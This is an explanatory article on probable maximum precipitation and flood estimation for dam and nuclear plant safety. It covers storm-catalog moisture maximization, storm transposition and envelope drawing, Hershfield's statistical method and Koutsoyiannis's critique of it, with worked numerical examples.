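# Probable maximum precipitation and physical upper bounds on hazards

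## What is a probable maximum storm or flood, and why do engineers design for one?

Probable maximum precipitation (PMP) traditionally means the greatest depth of rain that is physically possible at a given place and season, for a given duration and area. The probable maximum flood (PMF) is the flood that would result if that rain fell on a drainage basin already in conditions that favor flooding. Engineers use both to design and check structures whose failure would probably kill people, chiefly large dams and nuclear power plants. They have done so in the United States for more than 75 years, according to the National Academies' *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024).

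The review covers many structures. The National Academies counted 16,564 "high-hazard" dams among the 91,750 in the national inventory in July 2023, and the country also has about 50 nuclear plants. A dam is "high-hazard" if its failure would probably kill people, whatever its condition, so new housing in the valley below can move a sound dam into the class.

### A spillway must have some size

A reservoir can store part of a flood, but the rest has to leave through the spillway, the structure that carries water over or around the dam. If water arrives faster than the spillway can release it for long enough to fill the spare storage, the reservoir rises over the top of the dam. A concrete dam may survive this, but an earth embankment often breaches because the flow cuts into it. About 82 percent of the high-hazard dams are earth embankments. Overtopping accounts for roughly 34 percent of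 American dam failures, according to *Extreme floods do occur*, an undated page of lessons for dam engineers. The wave from a breach can be far larger than any flood the river could produce naturally. When South Fork Dam in Pennsylvania failed in 1889, the water killed more than 2,200 people in and around Johnstown.

Engineers have to design a spillway to pass a particular flood, which in the United States is called the inflow design flood. The standard federal guidance on choosing it is *Selecting and Accommodating Inflow Design Floods for Dams* (2013), from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). Choosing a very large flood for safety costs money and has other drawbacks. FEMA points out that a wider spillway can send more water downstream in frequent, moderate floods, and that a higher dam releases a bigger wave if it fails.

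Designing for the largest storm or flood that nature can produce seems to remove the need to decide what chance of disaster is tolerable, because a flood large enough to cause one could not happen.

### From rain to a flood at the dam

The National Weather Service and the main federal dam builders, the Army Corps of Engineers and the Bureau of Reclamation, agreed on the usual American definition of probable maximum precipitation (PMP) in 1982. It is "theoretically" the greatest depth of precipitation "physically possible" for a given duration, over a storm area of a given size, at a particular location and time of year. The World Meteorological Organization's 2009 definition replaces "physically" with "meteorologically", allows the area to be either that of a storm or the watershed above a planned structure, and adds that the value makes "no allowance" for long-term climatic trends.

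PMP is therefore a set of depths, one for each combination of duration and area, and they need not all come from the same storm. Thunderstorms probably set the limit for a small basin over a few hours, while broad weather systems set it for large basins over days. The distinction matters because half of the high-hazard dams have less than about 8 square miles of land draining to them.

To turn the PMP into a flood, an engineer first places the storm over the actual basin. Some of the rain falls outside the basin because the storm and the basin have different shapes. The engineer then subtracts the water that soaks into the ground, assuming severe starting conditions such as ground that is already wet or snow that is ready to melt. The rest is runoff, and the classic tool for converting it into river flow is the unit hydrograph, invented in the 1930s. This is the curve of flow against time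 that one inch of runoff, from a storm of fixed length, produces at the dam, and four inches produce four times the flow at every moment.

In a hypothetical basin of about 8 square miles, one inch of runoff generated in an hour produces flows of 1,000, 2,500 and 1,500 cubic feet per second over three successive hours. If a storm generates 4 inches of runoff in its first hour and 6 in its second, the two responses overlap, and the flow peaks in the third hour at 4 × 1,500 + 6 × 2,500 = 21,000 cubic feet per second. If the 6 inches come first, the peak drops to 19,000. Because the same total can produce different peaks, the engineer has to choose the worst timing of the rain as well as the worst depth.

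The last step is to calculate how this flood would pass through the reservoir. In each time interval, the reservoir stores any inflow that the spillway does not release. The stored volume determines the water level, which determines how much the spillway releases in the next interval. If the highest level stays safely below the top of the dam, the spillway is big enough.

The National Academies' *Safety of Dams* (1985) ranked the intensity and duration of rain above every other influence on the probable maximum flood (PMF). Engineers' choices about other conditions also affect the estimate, and FEMA found that agencies differ in how they make them. FEMA's glossary describes the PMF as the flood from the most severe combination of conditions that is "reasonably possible", which leaves much to the engineer's judgment.

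### How the idea arose

Early American dam designers relied on judgment and high-water marks. A more systematic approach began in Ohio after the flood of March 1913. Nine to eleven inches of rain fell in three days on ground that a hard winter had left saturated, and more than 360 people died in the valley of the Great Miami River, according to the Miami Conservancy District's *Great Flood of 1913*. Across Ohio, Indiana and neighbouring states, the toll passed 600. Residents raised about $2 million for a plan to prevent a repeat and hired the engineer Arthur Morgan to draw it up. The Miami Conservancy District, a public body, was formed in June 1915 to carry out the plan.

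Morgan settled on a flow 40 percent above that of 1913 and proposed a chain of normally dry basins to hold it back, as *Arthur Morgan Ushers in the Era of Engineered Flood Control* recounts. This flow was a record flood plus a margin, not a physical limit. To estimate how much rain the valley might receive, the District's engineers compiled extreme storms from around the country (a storm catalog) and worked out rules for placing those storms over their own river (storm transposition). Both methods remain central to PMP work.

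Robert Horton, the leading American hydrologist of the time, made the stronger claim that rainfall has an upper bound, arguing from both statistics and physics. He remarked that a small stream can no more produce a great Mississippi flood than "an ordinary barnyard fowl" can lay "an egg a yard in diameter". The Weather Bureau reprinted the remark in 1960. It is a good argument that a limit exists, but it gives almost no help in locating it, because the hard cases are floods slightly larger than any yet seen.

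Federal agencies took up the work of finding upper limits on rainfall when dam building accelerated in the 1930s. The Army Corps of Engineers adopted the District's storm catalog, and in 1937 the Weather Bureau set up a Hydrometeorology Section with the task of "determining limiting rates of precipitation". Its meteorologists added a correction for storms that had less moisture than they could have had. At first they made estimates for individual dams, but in 1947 they published estimates for the whole country east of the 105th meridian, which runs through Denver.

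Those early reports used the term "maximum possible precipitation". A 1956 Weather Bureau report was the first in the series to use "probable maximum precipitation" instead, and it described the two terms as synonymous. The Bureau explained in 1960, in a passage the National Academies reprint, that data and understanding were too uncertain to justify "possible", and that the new name was not meant to make the values "any different". Salas, Anderson and Papalexiou, in *PMP and Climate Variability and Change*, argue that the old name implied that structures built to the maximum had zero risk of failure, a position that had to be abandoned as more extreme storms were recorded. They read the modern PMP as a quantity with a very small chance of being exceeded.

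These accounts are compatible as history, but they leave the term with two meanings. The 1982 definition still contains the words "physically possible". The name suggests a likelihood, though nobody attaches one to the number. (FEMA's glossary even defines "probable" as likely to occur, which is about the last thing anyone would say of a PMF.)

### Three things called the maximum

Much of the argument over PMP gets easier to follow once three different quantities have different names.

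A physical upper bound is the value that nature cannot exceed, if there is one, whether or not anyone knows it. In a 1964 handbook chapter, the meteorologist Gilman argued that rainfall must have one. We can certainly name a depth that rainfall over an area cannot exceed, so there must be a smallest such depth, and that is the maximum. The reasoning holds, but it would hold equally well if the maximum were several times any depth in the published reports.

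A published estimate is the number in the report that engineers use. Estimates for the eastern United States rose by 10 to 30 percent between 1947 and 1978, while a later study for Colorado and New Mexico cut earlier values by as much as 62 percent in places. The atmosphere's limits changed far less over that time; the estimates changed because meteorologists revised their data and judgments. A storm that exceeds an estimate proves it too low, as the World Meteorological Organization acknowledged in its 1973 manual, but an estimate that is far too high can go unchallenged for as long as people use it.

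A probability distribution fitted to the largest daily rainfall of each year at a gauge may end at a finite depth, above which the probability is zero. This endpoint is a statistical estimate that depends on the type of curve and the few dozen readings used to fit it, so another year of data will change it. A storm next spring may exceed it, or it may be higher than is physically possible.

Someone who writes that a dam "can withstand the maximum flood" has nearly always checked the dam against a published estimate of that flood, but readers tend to think the claim refers to the physical upper bound.

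### Designing to a stated probability

Instead of designing for a maximum, engineers can design for a flood with a known chance of being exceeded. The annual exceedance probability (AEP) is the chance that a given value is exceeded at least once in a year. Its inverse is the return period, so an AEP of 1 percent corresponds to the "100-year flood". The return period is only an average spacing over a very long time, so 100-year floods can occur in consecutive years, but the name misleads people by suggesting a schedule.

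What the owner of a dam wants to know is the chance over the structure's life. Let p be the AEP. The chance of getting through one year without an exceedance is 1 − p. If the years are independent and p stays constant, the chance of getting through n years is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of at least one exceedance is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

| Annual exceedance probability | Chance of at least one exceedance in 50 years | In 100 years |
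|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 39.5% | 63.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.005% | 0.01% |

For small probabilities the answer is close to n times p, so a 1-in-10,000 flood has about a 1 percent chance of occurring in a century. The simple formula applies only when both conditions hold, so it fails when a warming climate or a newly paved catchment changes p from year to year.

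Small chances of failure at individual dams also add up across thousands of dams. If every high-hazard dam in the country had a spillway sized for exactly the 1-in-10,000 flood, floods would exceed the design at an average of 1.7 dams a year. *Extreme floods do occur* reports that at least 25 storms in the United States between 2010 and 2019 brought rain rarer than the 1,000-year level. That count is less surprising given how many places in a large country could get such rain.

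American practice mixes the two approaches. Without a more detailed study, FEMA recommends the PMF for high-hazard dams, the 1,000-year flood for dams whose failure would do serious damage but probably kill no one, and the 100-year flood for the rest. The PMF is often many times larger than the 100-year flood, so a dam's hazard class can greatly change the flood it is designed for.

Engineers design for the probable maximum partly for practical reasons. It is inexpensive to apply, easy to explain and usually conservative, and it doesn't require estimating the probability of floods larger than any on record. According to FEMA, ordinary flood records can support credible estimates only up to about the 1,000-year flood. Several states have nonetheless commissioned rainfall estimates for probabilities as low as 1 in a million, which require strong assumptions about how similar extreme rainfall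 is across a region.

Without a probability for the maximum, however, a dam's owner cannot compare risks. A committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers noted in 1988 that a storm of PMP size is more probable in some parts of the country than in others, so two dams built to the same standard may not be equally safe. An owner with a limited budget also cannot tell whether to spend the next million dollars on a larger spillway or on stopping seepage through the foundation, which may be more likely to cause that dam to fail. Regulators are divided. In a survey that FEMA published in 2012, only 51 percent of the state and federal officials who responded thought PMP or PMF was a reasonable criterion for high-hazard dams.

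Engineering practice has been moving towards probability since about 1995, when the Bureau of Reclamation made risk the main basis of its dam safety decisions. The American Nuclear Society dropped the probable maximum flood from its design standard in 2019, although the Nuclear Regulatory Commission still uses PMP in its reviews. The 2024 committee proposed redefining PMP itself as a depth with an extremely low annual probability. Agencies that base decisions on risk plot flood size against annual probability, but they still commonly take the PMF as the upper limit of the curve, where data are lacking. The National Academies observe that this assumes the published estimate adequately approximates the physical bound.

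## How is probable maximum precipitation calculated from past storms?

Meteorologists base published PMP estimates on the heaviest rainfalls on record. They scale each storm up as if the air had been as moist as it could get, move it to the place of interest, adjust it for the new surroundings and draw a smooth curve over the largest results. The World Meteorological Organization's *Manual on Estimation of Probable Maximum Precipitation (PMP)* (2009) describes this method for large regions, along with several others, including one that uses only rain gauge statistics. According to the National Academies, the basic equation has not changed since the 1940s.

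The arithmetic is easy. Most of the disagreement is about which storms to use, how much moisture to assume, and how far a storm may be moved from where it occurred.

### Collecting the storms

Ordinary rain gauges miss most of the heaviest rain because the core of a violent storm may be only a few miles across and hourly gauges are far apart. After a great storm, investigators therefore look for anything that stood open to the sky and collected water. They divide the volume of water by the area of the opening to get the depth of rain. Hydrologists call this a bucket survey, although the container is often not a bucket. A cattle trough at D'Hanis, Texas, gave a depth of 560 mm in 2 hours 45 minutes in May 1935, and a mason jar near Smethport, Pennsylvania, gave 780 mm in four and a half hours in July 1942. Both are world records for their durations.

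The Smethport storm missed every standard gauge, and its world-record rainfall depends on a measurement from a jar, so some suspicion is reasonable. But investigators collected more than 400 measurements after the storm, enough to map the rain in detail. The National Academies note that river flows and debris flows in the area were comparably extreme, which makes a gross error in the rainfall less likely.

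An analyst then turns the measurements into a depth-area-duration table. The analyst draws lines on a map of the storm through points that had equal rain, calculates the average depth inside each line, and repeats this for the wettest 6 hours, the wettest 12 hours and so on. The standard table runs from 10 to as much as 20,000 square miles and from 6 to 72 hours or more, according to the National Academies. Average depth falls as the area grows, because the most intense rain covers only a small area. In the Australian tables that the World Meteorological Organization reprints, the starting depth for a six-hour storm over smooth terrain is 879 mm across 2.6 square kilometers and 544 mm across 847 square kilometers.

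The 1936 edition of the American storm catalog held 283 storms, all from the eastern United States between 1891 and 1933. PMP work is still based on the Army Corps of Engineers' later version. Storms often entered the catalog because they caused damage. Investigators studied D'Hanis closely because people had died there, and Smethport because the flood had wrecked railroads. A similar storm over uninhabited land was less likely to be surveyed, and funding for surveys shrank after federal agencies completed their last major dam in the early 1980s. River records contain many extreme flood peaks with little or no matching rainfall data, so the catalog must be missing many storms of PMP size. Weather radar has filled part of the gap since the 1990s, though its estimates for the most extreme storms need correcting against ground measurements.

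The catalog is therefore a collection of known disasters, and nobody can say how many years of weather it represents.

### Scaling up the moisture

The depth of rain at a point is the average rate of rainfall multiplied by its duration. Doswell and colleagues broke the rate down further in 1996, in a framework for forecasters that the National Academies also use:

$$P = E \times q \times w \times D$$

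Here P is the depth of rain and D is its duration. The ascent, w, is the average speed at which saturated air rises in the storm. The moisture, q, is the mass of water vapor carried by each kilogram of air entering at the base. The efficiency, E, is roughly the share of that vapor that reaches the ground as rain. It approaches 1 in the heaviest storms and can briefly exceed 1 when winds carry in raindrops from the sides. If air rises at 5 meters per second with 15 grams of vapor per kilogram, and the efficiency is 1, rain falls at about 270 mm an hour. (That takes a cubic meter of air to weigh a kilogram. Strictly, the equation needs the density of air in it, but the density will cancel below.)

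Moisture is fairly easy to estimate. Ascent is hard to measure even now, and for a storm in 1935 or 1942 there is no measurement at all. Weather Bureau meteorologists got round this in the 1940s by using the storm's own rainfall as the measure of its winds. Dividing the equation by q gives the part they could not observe:

$$E \times w \times D = \frac{P_{\text{observed}}}{q_{\text{storm}}}$$

Suppose that the storm already had the largest value of E × w × D that nature can produce for that duration. The most rain possible is then this value multiplied by the largest possible moisture:

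$$\text{PMP} = P_{\text{observed}} \times \frac{q_{\text{max}}}{q_{\text{storm}}}$$

In practice, analysts replace q with precipitable water, the depth of liquid that would collect if all the vapor in a column of air condensed. For example, a hypothetical storm drops 500 mm of rain in 24 hours over 1,000 square kilometers, from air with 60 mm of precipitable water. If precipitable water in that place can reach 75 mm at that season, the ratio is 75/60 = 1.25, so the maximized rainfall is 500 × 1.25 = 625 mm.

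This storm dropped more than eight times the 60 mm of water that was overhead at any one moment. Winds carried in the rest as vapor during the storm. Moisture maximization adjusts the 60 mm but not the winds.

Few direct measurements exist of the water vapor in old storms, so analysts usually infer it from the dew point, the temperature at which cooling air becomes saturated. They trace the air that fed the storm upwind and choose a representative dew point from weather stations there. They then assume the whole column of air was saturated and calculate how much vapor it held. They calculate the maximum vapor the same way, using the highest dew point on the climate maps for that place and season. By custom, they may use the maximum for a date two weeks closer to the warm season, so for a storm on April 16 they would use the maximum for April 30.

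At these temperatures, a difference of one degree Celsius in the dew point changes precipitable water by roughly 9 percent. If a second analyst chose a dew point one degree lower for the hypothetical storm, its precipitable water would fall to about 55 mm and the result would rise from 625 to about 680 mm. The National Academies found that analysts reach different values and that outsiders have trouble reproducing them. There may be no station upwind, and near coasts analysts often have to use the sea temperature instead. In broad frontal storms, the rising air can slide for hundreds of kilometers over a cooler layer, and the surface dew point then indicates little about that air's moisture.

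The "maximum" moisture is typically the 100-year dew point or a sea surface temperature two standard deviations above the average, neither of which is an upper limit.

Analysts also cap the ratio at 1.5 to avoid over-adjusting. If the hypothetical storm had held only 45 mm of precipitable water, the formula would give a ratio of 1.67 and a rainfall of 833 mm, which the cap would cut to 750 mm. The National Academies found no clear justification for choosing 1.5. The cap would be unnecessary if rain really rose in proportion to moisture, because a ratio of 1.9 would then be as sound as a ratio of 1.1.

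### More moisture changes the storm

The formula assumes that a storm given more moisture would keep the same ascent, but the added moisture could strengthen the ascent. Vapor releases heat when it condenses, which makes the air more buoyant, so it rises faster and draws in more air from below. In June 1947, a storm at Holt, Missouri, dropped 305 mm of rain in 42 minutes, and its bursts of intensity came as the inflowing air grew moister.

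When simulations change the moisture in an intense storm, rainfall typically does not change in proportion. For one-hour extremes, recent research summarized by the National Academies suggests that the percentage increase in rainfall is 1.5 to 2 times the percentage increase in moisture. With 25 percent more moisture, such a storm would produce about 37 to 50 percent more rain, but the formula adds only 25 percent. Over longer durations, rainfall may be roughly proportional to moisture. The formula therefore probably underestimates rainfall from short, intense storms over small basins, where many high-hazard dams stand.

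Extra moisture can also reduce the rain a storm drops on one place. A cluster of thunderstorms produces the most rain when the edge of the cold air flowing out beneath it stays still, so that new cells keep forming over the same ground. The edge stays still only if evaporating rain and melting hail cool the air by the right amount. A slight change in moisture can set the edge moving and spread the rain over a wider area. Models show a similar effect in atmospheric rivers, the long, narrow bands of moist air that bring heavy rain to the American West Coast. Toride and colleagues found in 2019 that saturating the air at the edges of the modeled region does not necessarily produce the most rain over a given watershed (cited in Mure-Ravaud, 2026, *On Using Medium-Range Ensemble Forecasts for Storm Transposition of Synoptic-Scale Systems*).

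The National Academies point out that the method may not need ascent and moisture to be strictly independent within each storm. It might be enough if the strongest ascent were uncorrelated with the greatest moisture across the whole population of great storms. But they still conclude that research contradicts the assumption, because the inflow of air tends to strengthen as moisture increases.

### Was any storm strong enough?

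The derivation also assumed that the observed storm had the greatest possible E × w × D. In practice, the assumption is only that at least one storm in the sample had maximum efficiency, a term that here also covers the ascent. The National Weather Service stated this assumption in its 1994 report on the Pacific Northwest and called it necessary because meteorologists do not fully know what produces the most extreme rain.

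That is a reason to make the assumption, but it does not show that the assumption is true. The catalog cannot show this either, because every catalog has a largest storm, whether or not that storm came close to a limit. A storm at Rapidan, Virginia, in June 1995 now sets the PMP for durations under six hours across large parts of the central Appalachians, because its adjusted rainfall is the largest there. A catalog that closed in 1994 would not have included it. Hurricane Harvey in 2017 raises the same doubt about longer storms. Li and colleagues estimated in 2020 that Harvey would have dropped much more rain at its wettest point if it had followed the slower track in earlier forecasts.

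Meteorologists chose not to maximize the winds as well, because they consider it unrealistic to combine the highest value of every factor. According to the Weather Service's 1999 report for California, the other factors act "in a lesser manner" to avoid "an unreasonable compounding of extremes".

This restraint is sensible, but the resulting estimate may fall above or below the physical upper bound. It is too low if no storm in the catalog had winds near the maximum possible, and it may be too high if the strongest winds never coincide with the moistest air. Both errors can affect the same estimate.

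### Moving the storm

Few small basins have had an extreme storm while anyone was measuring. Storm transposition enlarges the sample by including storms that hit elsewhere. If two places have similar weather and terrain, a meteorologist treats a storm that hit one as possible in the other. A few decades of records over a wide region then substitute for a much longer record at one site.

Deciding where the region ends takes judgment. The Miami Conservancy District's engineers had to make this decision at the start, when they considered a July 1916 storm on the eastern edge of the Blue Ridge in North Carolina. It was much wetter than any other storm in their catalog. They left it out because, in Arthur Morgan's words, "such storms cannot cross the mountain barrier". That may well be right, but including the storm would have greatly enlarged the one they had to plan for.

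The Smethport storm is the standard example of how much depends on such judgments. The federal reports for the eastern United States treat it as possible anywhere in a belt about 1,000 miles long, from northern Alabama to central New York. The belt's eastern edge runs close to the western crest of the Appalachians, again on the assumption that this kind of storm cannot cross the mountains. The National Academies called the boundary plausible but found no compelling scientific argument for it.

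Over large parts of the East, PMP for durations under a day depends strongly on whether a site is inside that belt. Smethport's 780 mm in four and a half hours is already a world record, and even a modest moisture ratio of 1.1 would raise it to 858 mm. Several recent state studies restricted the regions where Smethport and a few other crucial storms could be applied. Largely for that reason, their estimates were 20 to 60 percent lower than the federal ones.

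Classifying storms by type adds to the difficulty. Analysts calculate PMP separately for local thunderstorms, broad frontal storms and tropical storms, and a storm's type affects where else they assume it could have occurred. In 2021, the remnants of Hurricane Ida brought rain of PMP size to the northeastern United States at durations under four hours. A meteorologist could reasonably classify that storm as tropical, extratropical or local, and the choice would change PMP estimates for places the storm didn't reach.

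The meteorologists carrying out each study decide on the transposition region, often with a review board. Mure-Ravaud proposes a less subjective test that uses archived weather forecasts. A forecasting center runs its model many times from slightly different starting conditions, and the storm may take a different path in each run. The transposition region is then everywhere that the storm's rain fell in at least one run. This would give a physical reason for including a place, but it would not produce a sharp boundary, because the region grows as the number of runs increases.

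### Adjusting for the new place

A storm would have less moisture available in a cooler or higher place, so analysts multiply its maximized rainfall by the ratio of the maximum precipitable water at the new location to the maximum at the original one. If the new basin in the example can have at most 67.5 mm of precipitable water, compared with 75 mm where the storm occurred, the factor is 0.90 and the rainfall becomes 625 × 0.90 = 562.5 mm, or about 563 mm.

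The two moisture steps partly cancel when written together:

$$500 \times \frac{75}{60} \times \frac{67.5}{75} = 500 \times \frac{67.5}{60} = 562.5$$

The maximum at the storm's original location drops out. What remains is the most moisture the new place can have, divided by what the storm really had. An error in the storm's own dew point therefore follows it to every basin it visits. (If the cap of 1.5 applies, the cancellation fails, and the old location matters after all.)

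Mountainous terrain requires further adjustment factors. If a ridge stands between the basin and its source of moisture, analysts count only the vapor above the height of the ridge. If 54 of the 67.5 mm were above it, the factor would be 0.80 and the rainfall would drop to 450 mm. This method assumes that the ridge removes the bottom layers of air, but real air rises, mixes and flows around obstacles. It also ignores any moisture that the original storm had already lost crossing mountains on its own path.

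Slopes can also add rain by forcing moist air upward. The older federal technique split a storm's rain into a part due to the weather system and a part due to the terrain, and moved only the first part to the new location. Recent studies have dropped this technique because it was so complicated. They commonly multiply the storm's rainfall by the ratio of the 100-year rainfall at the new location to that at the old one, which is convenient because federal maps of 100-year rainfall already exist. But the ratio also reflects differences in moisture, in the number of gauges and in the statistical curves fitted to the gauge records. In the Upper Ohio Valley, 100-year rainfall for durations under a day is lower than in the surrounding area, while PMP is higher, so the ratio would push PMP estimates in the wrong direction. Some studies apply such ratios even where there are no mountains, a practice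 the National Academies say regulators should discourage.

### Drawing the envelope

The last step combines the adjusted storms. Suppose two other storms, a short thunderstorm and a slow tropical storm, also qualify for the hypothetical basin. All depths below are averages over 1,000 square kilometers, after every adjustment.

| | 6 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm from the example | 300 mm | 430 mm | 563 mm | 600 mm |
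| Thunderstorm | 410 mm | 440 mm | 450 mm | 450 mm |
| Tropical storm | 210 mm | 330 mm | 500 mm | 740 mm |
| Largest of the three | 410 mm | 440 mm | 563 mm | 740 mm |
| Smooth envelope (PMP) | 410 mm | 490 mm | 563 mm | 740 mm |

The largest values barely increase between 6 and 12 hours and then jump. An analyst would attribute the flat stretch to having only three storms, and draw a smooth curve that touches the largest values at 6, 24 and 72 hours and passes above the one at 12. The 12-hour PMP is then 490 mm, although no adjusted storm exceeded 440 mm in 12 hours. Analysts also smooth the values across areas of different sizes, and finally across the map.

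Filling gaps this way is reasonable, since the next storm could easily produce the missing 12-hour rainfall. But the extra 50 mm comes from the analyst's judgment of where a smooth curve should run, and another analyst might have drawn it at 470 or 510 mm. The National Academies object that neither storm physics nor statistical theory provides a basis for the curve, and that there are no formal written rules for drawing it.

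Many state studies since 2013 have skipped the envelope and assigned storms to fixed zones without smoothing across the borders. The resulting maps for Virginia, Texas, Colorado and New Mexico have abrupt jumps where one zone meets the next, so two neighboring dams can have quite different "maximum" storms. Skipping the envelope also generally lowers the estimates.

### Why practitioners defend the method

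Each PMP value can be traced to a particular storm, and reviewers can challenge each numerical adjustment. *Probable Maximum Precipitation Study for Virginia* (Kappel, Hultstrand and colleagues, 2015) is a fair example of current practice. It gives values for every 2.5 square miles of the state, and a board of outside experts met four times to review the work. The appendices include the storm data, the computer script for the calculation and the board's letters. Kappel and colleagues acknowledge that setting the maximization factors and transposition limits involved subjective judgment, and they made conservative assumptions where the data left them uncertain.

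This openness is valuable because a dam owner facing an expensive new spillway can see where the number came from. It does not make the number reproducible, since a reader can check the division of 75 by 60 but not whether 60 was the right reading.

Practitioners can also cite decades of experience in support of PMP estimates. The World Meteorological Organization's 1986 manual described the results as having "virtually no risk of being exceeded". Long use has given agencies a common standard, but it is weaker evidence that the values are correct. Storms near PMP are so rare at any one dam that most spillways would have survived those decades even if the estimates had been much too low.

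The claim of a safety margin is harder to assess. Pairing a great storm with very moist air, assuming a saturated column and drawing the curve above the data all raise the estimate. Missing storms, the cap of 1.5, narrow transposition regions and the assumption that ascent does not grow with moisture lower it. The World Meteorological Organization concedes that no method exists for measuring the accuracy of the result. Analysts can vary their inputs at random and see how much the estimate changes, but this measures only the uncertainty they assigned to those inputs. It does not capture the error from having too few storms in the catalog, which would remain even if every expert agreed about every storm.

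For a long time, the best argument for the method was that nobody had a better one. A National Academies committee knew about most of these flaws in 1994 but saw "no compelling argument for making immediate widespread changes", partly because there was no better method. The 2024 committee concluded that the current methods lack a solid scientific foundation and recommended eventually replacing them with weather models. But Tarouilly and Tomlinson (2025) point out in *Probable Maximum Precipitation (PMP)* that most model-based work to date keeps the old logic. Researchers still push storms toward a plausible maximum, but they calculate the rain from atmospheric physics instead of multiplying the observed rain by a ratio.

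## Can a maximum be read directly from rainfall records?

Gauges miss most of the heaviest storms, but unlike a storm catalog, a gauge record covers every year at one location, including years without major storms, so an analyst knows how many years of weather it represents. Two methods estimate a maximum from measured rainfall depths alone, without dew points or a judgment about whether a storm could have crossed the Appalachians.

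### Fifteen standard deviations

The hydrologist David Hershfield proposed a simple formula in *Estimating the Probable Maximum Precipitation* (1961). An analyst lists the largest 24-hour rainfall of each year at a gauge, calculates the mean and the standard deviation s (a measure of how widely the yearly values scatter), and adds K standard deviations to the mean:

$$\text{PMP} = \bar{x} + K s$$

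Hershfield set K at 15 based on records from 2,645 stations, about 90 percent of them in the United States, with some 95,000 station-years of readings in total. For each station, he calculated how many standard deviations the largest rainfall lay above the mean. Only four stations fell between 13 and 14.5, as Salas and colleagues report, and the highest value was just under 15.

According to the World Meteorological Organization's manual (WMO, 1973), Hershfield left each station's largest value out of its mean and standard deviation. He had to, because one huge reading inflates the standard deviation. In a 14-year record, no value can lie more than about 3.5 standard deviations above a mean that includes it. But a mean and standard deviation calculated from a dozen readings are unreliable, and the station that gave the value of 15 standard deviations had only 10 to 14 years of readings, according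 to Hershfield's data as summarized in *A probabilistic view of Hershfield's method for estimating probable maximum precipitation* (Koutsoyiannis, 1998). The 352 stations with 55 to 59 years of readings had far more chances to record an exceptional storm than the 208 stations in the shortest class, yet none of them exceeded 11.5.

The World Meteorological Organization points out that the method still involves a kind of transposition, but the analyst moves K instead of a storm. Using K = 15 in Athens assumes that the most extreme rainfall at any of 2,645 mostly American gauges, scaled to the local variability, could also happen there.

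Hershfield himself soon found that one value would not do. In 1965 he reported that 15 was too high for wet places and for durations under 24 hours, and too low for dry places. He replaced it with a chart on which K runs from 5 to 20. For 24-hour rainfall he later gave a formula, with the mean in millimeters:

$$K = 19 \times 10^{-0.000965\,\bar{x}}$$

A dry station whose yearly maximum averages 25 mm gets a K of about 18, and a very wet one averaging 300 mm gets less than 10. This makes sense if a single storm can more easily exceed the maximums of other years by a wide margin where most years bring no heavy downpour.

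Koutsoyiannis applied the method to Athens, where the record of yearly maximum daily rainfall runs from 1860 to 1995. The mean is 47.9 mm, the standard deviation is 21.7 mm and the chart gives a K of 17.2, so the PMP is

$$47.9 + 17.2 \times 21.7 \approx 421 \text{ mm}$$

Koutsoyiannis reports an estimated maximum of 424 mm. The wettest day in the 136-year record brought 150.8 mm, only 4.7 standard deviations above the mean, so most of the estimate comes from gauges at other sites.

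A gauge read once a day splits many storms across two readings, so analysts following the 1973 manual multiply results from such gauges by 1.13, which would raise the Athens figure to about 480 mm. They use other charts to adjust the mean and standard deviation for short records and outliers. The result applies to a single point, so they reduce it for basins larger than about 25 square kilometers.

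### Koutsoyiannis's 60,000-year rainfall

If K = 15 were close to a physical ceiling, the largest values from the 2,645 stations should cluster just below it. Koutsoyiannis plotted them against their probability, on a scale where one common type of unbounded distribution forms a straight line. The points curved upward, whereas a nearby ceiling would have flattened them, so more stations or longer records would probably have produced a K above 15. The 1986 edition of the World Meteorological Organization's manual mentions values of 25 to 30 in the United States and Canada.

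He then fitted an extreme value distribution to all the station-years together. Its shape parameter was 0.13, and a positive value means that the distribution has no upper limit. On this distribution, a rainfall 15 standard deviations above the mean has a return period of about 60,000 years. The chance of exceeding it at a given gauge in a century is about 0.17 percent. In a network as large as Hershfield's, however, one gauge would exceed it every 23 years on average.

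No value exceeded 15 in 95,000 station-years, which might suggest a return period of 95,000 years. The record is also compatible with a return period of 60,000 years, because a sample of that size would still have about a 20 percent chance of containing no exceedance.

The 60,000-year figure is rough because Koutsoyiannis treated deserts and wet coasts as one population, and treated neighboring gauges as independent even though they often record the same storm. He tested the first assumption with artificial records in which the shape parameter varied from station to station. When he applied Hershfield's adjustments to these records, K = 15 had a return period of 28,500 to 53,300 years, depending on how he let the parameter vary. The tail was unbounded on average in every version because he had built that into the simulations.

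He also found that Hershfield's later chart is equivalent to fixing the return period at 60,000 years and letting the shape parameter fall as the mean rises. For Athens, his formula gives a shape parameter of 0.160, and a direct fit to the city's 136-year record gives 0.161. This agreement is encouraging, but it comes from only one city. He concluded that 424 mm should be described as the 60,000-year rainfall rather than the PMP, with larger amounts possible but less likely.

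The same formula gives a negative parameter where the yearly maximum averages more than 373.5 mm, which would imply a finite maximum in the wettest places on Earth. Koutsoyiannis set the parameter to zero there because he saw no sufficient physical or empirical reason for a bound. Only 5 of Hershfield's roughly 2,700 points lay in that range, so the data could hardly have settled whether a bound exists. Koutsoyiannis's analysis is good evidence that 15 is not a ceiling, but it cannot exclude a higher one.

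### A curve over the world's records

The second method needs only a list of the greatest depths ever measured. The National Weather Service keeps one, which runs from one minute to two years. Its entries include the Holt storm in Missouri and the 26,470 mm that fell in twelve months at Cherrapunji, India. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the records lie close to a straight line. One version of the curve drawn over them, with R in inches and D in hours, is

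$$R = 16.4 \times D^{0.48}$$

The exponent is close to a half, so quadrupling the duration roughly doubles the rainfall depth. Koutsoyiannis found that Hershfield's K curves for one and two hours follow much the same rule.

The records under this neat line come from quite different weather: a Missouri thunderstorm, tropical cyclones hitting a mountainous island, and months of monsoon rain in India. No single storm follows the line from end to end, so its neatness does not make it a law of nature. The line also covers only rainfall that somebody happened to measure, whereas the envelope in a storm-based PMP study covers storms scaled up for moisture.

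For 72 hours, the formula gives 16.4 × 7.79 = 127.8 inches, or about 3,245 mm. This nearly matches the 3,240 mm that fell on the Indian Ocean island of La Réunion during Cyclone Hyacinthe in 1980, which was the 72-hour record until 2007.

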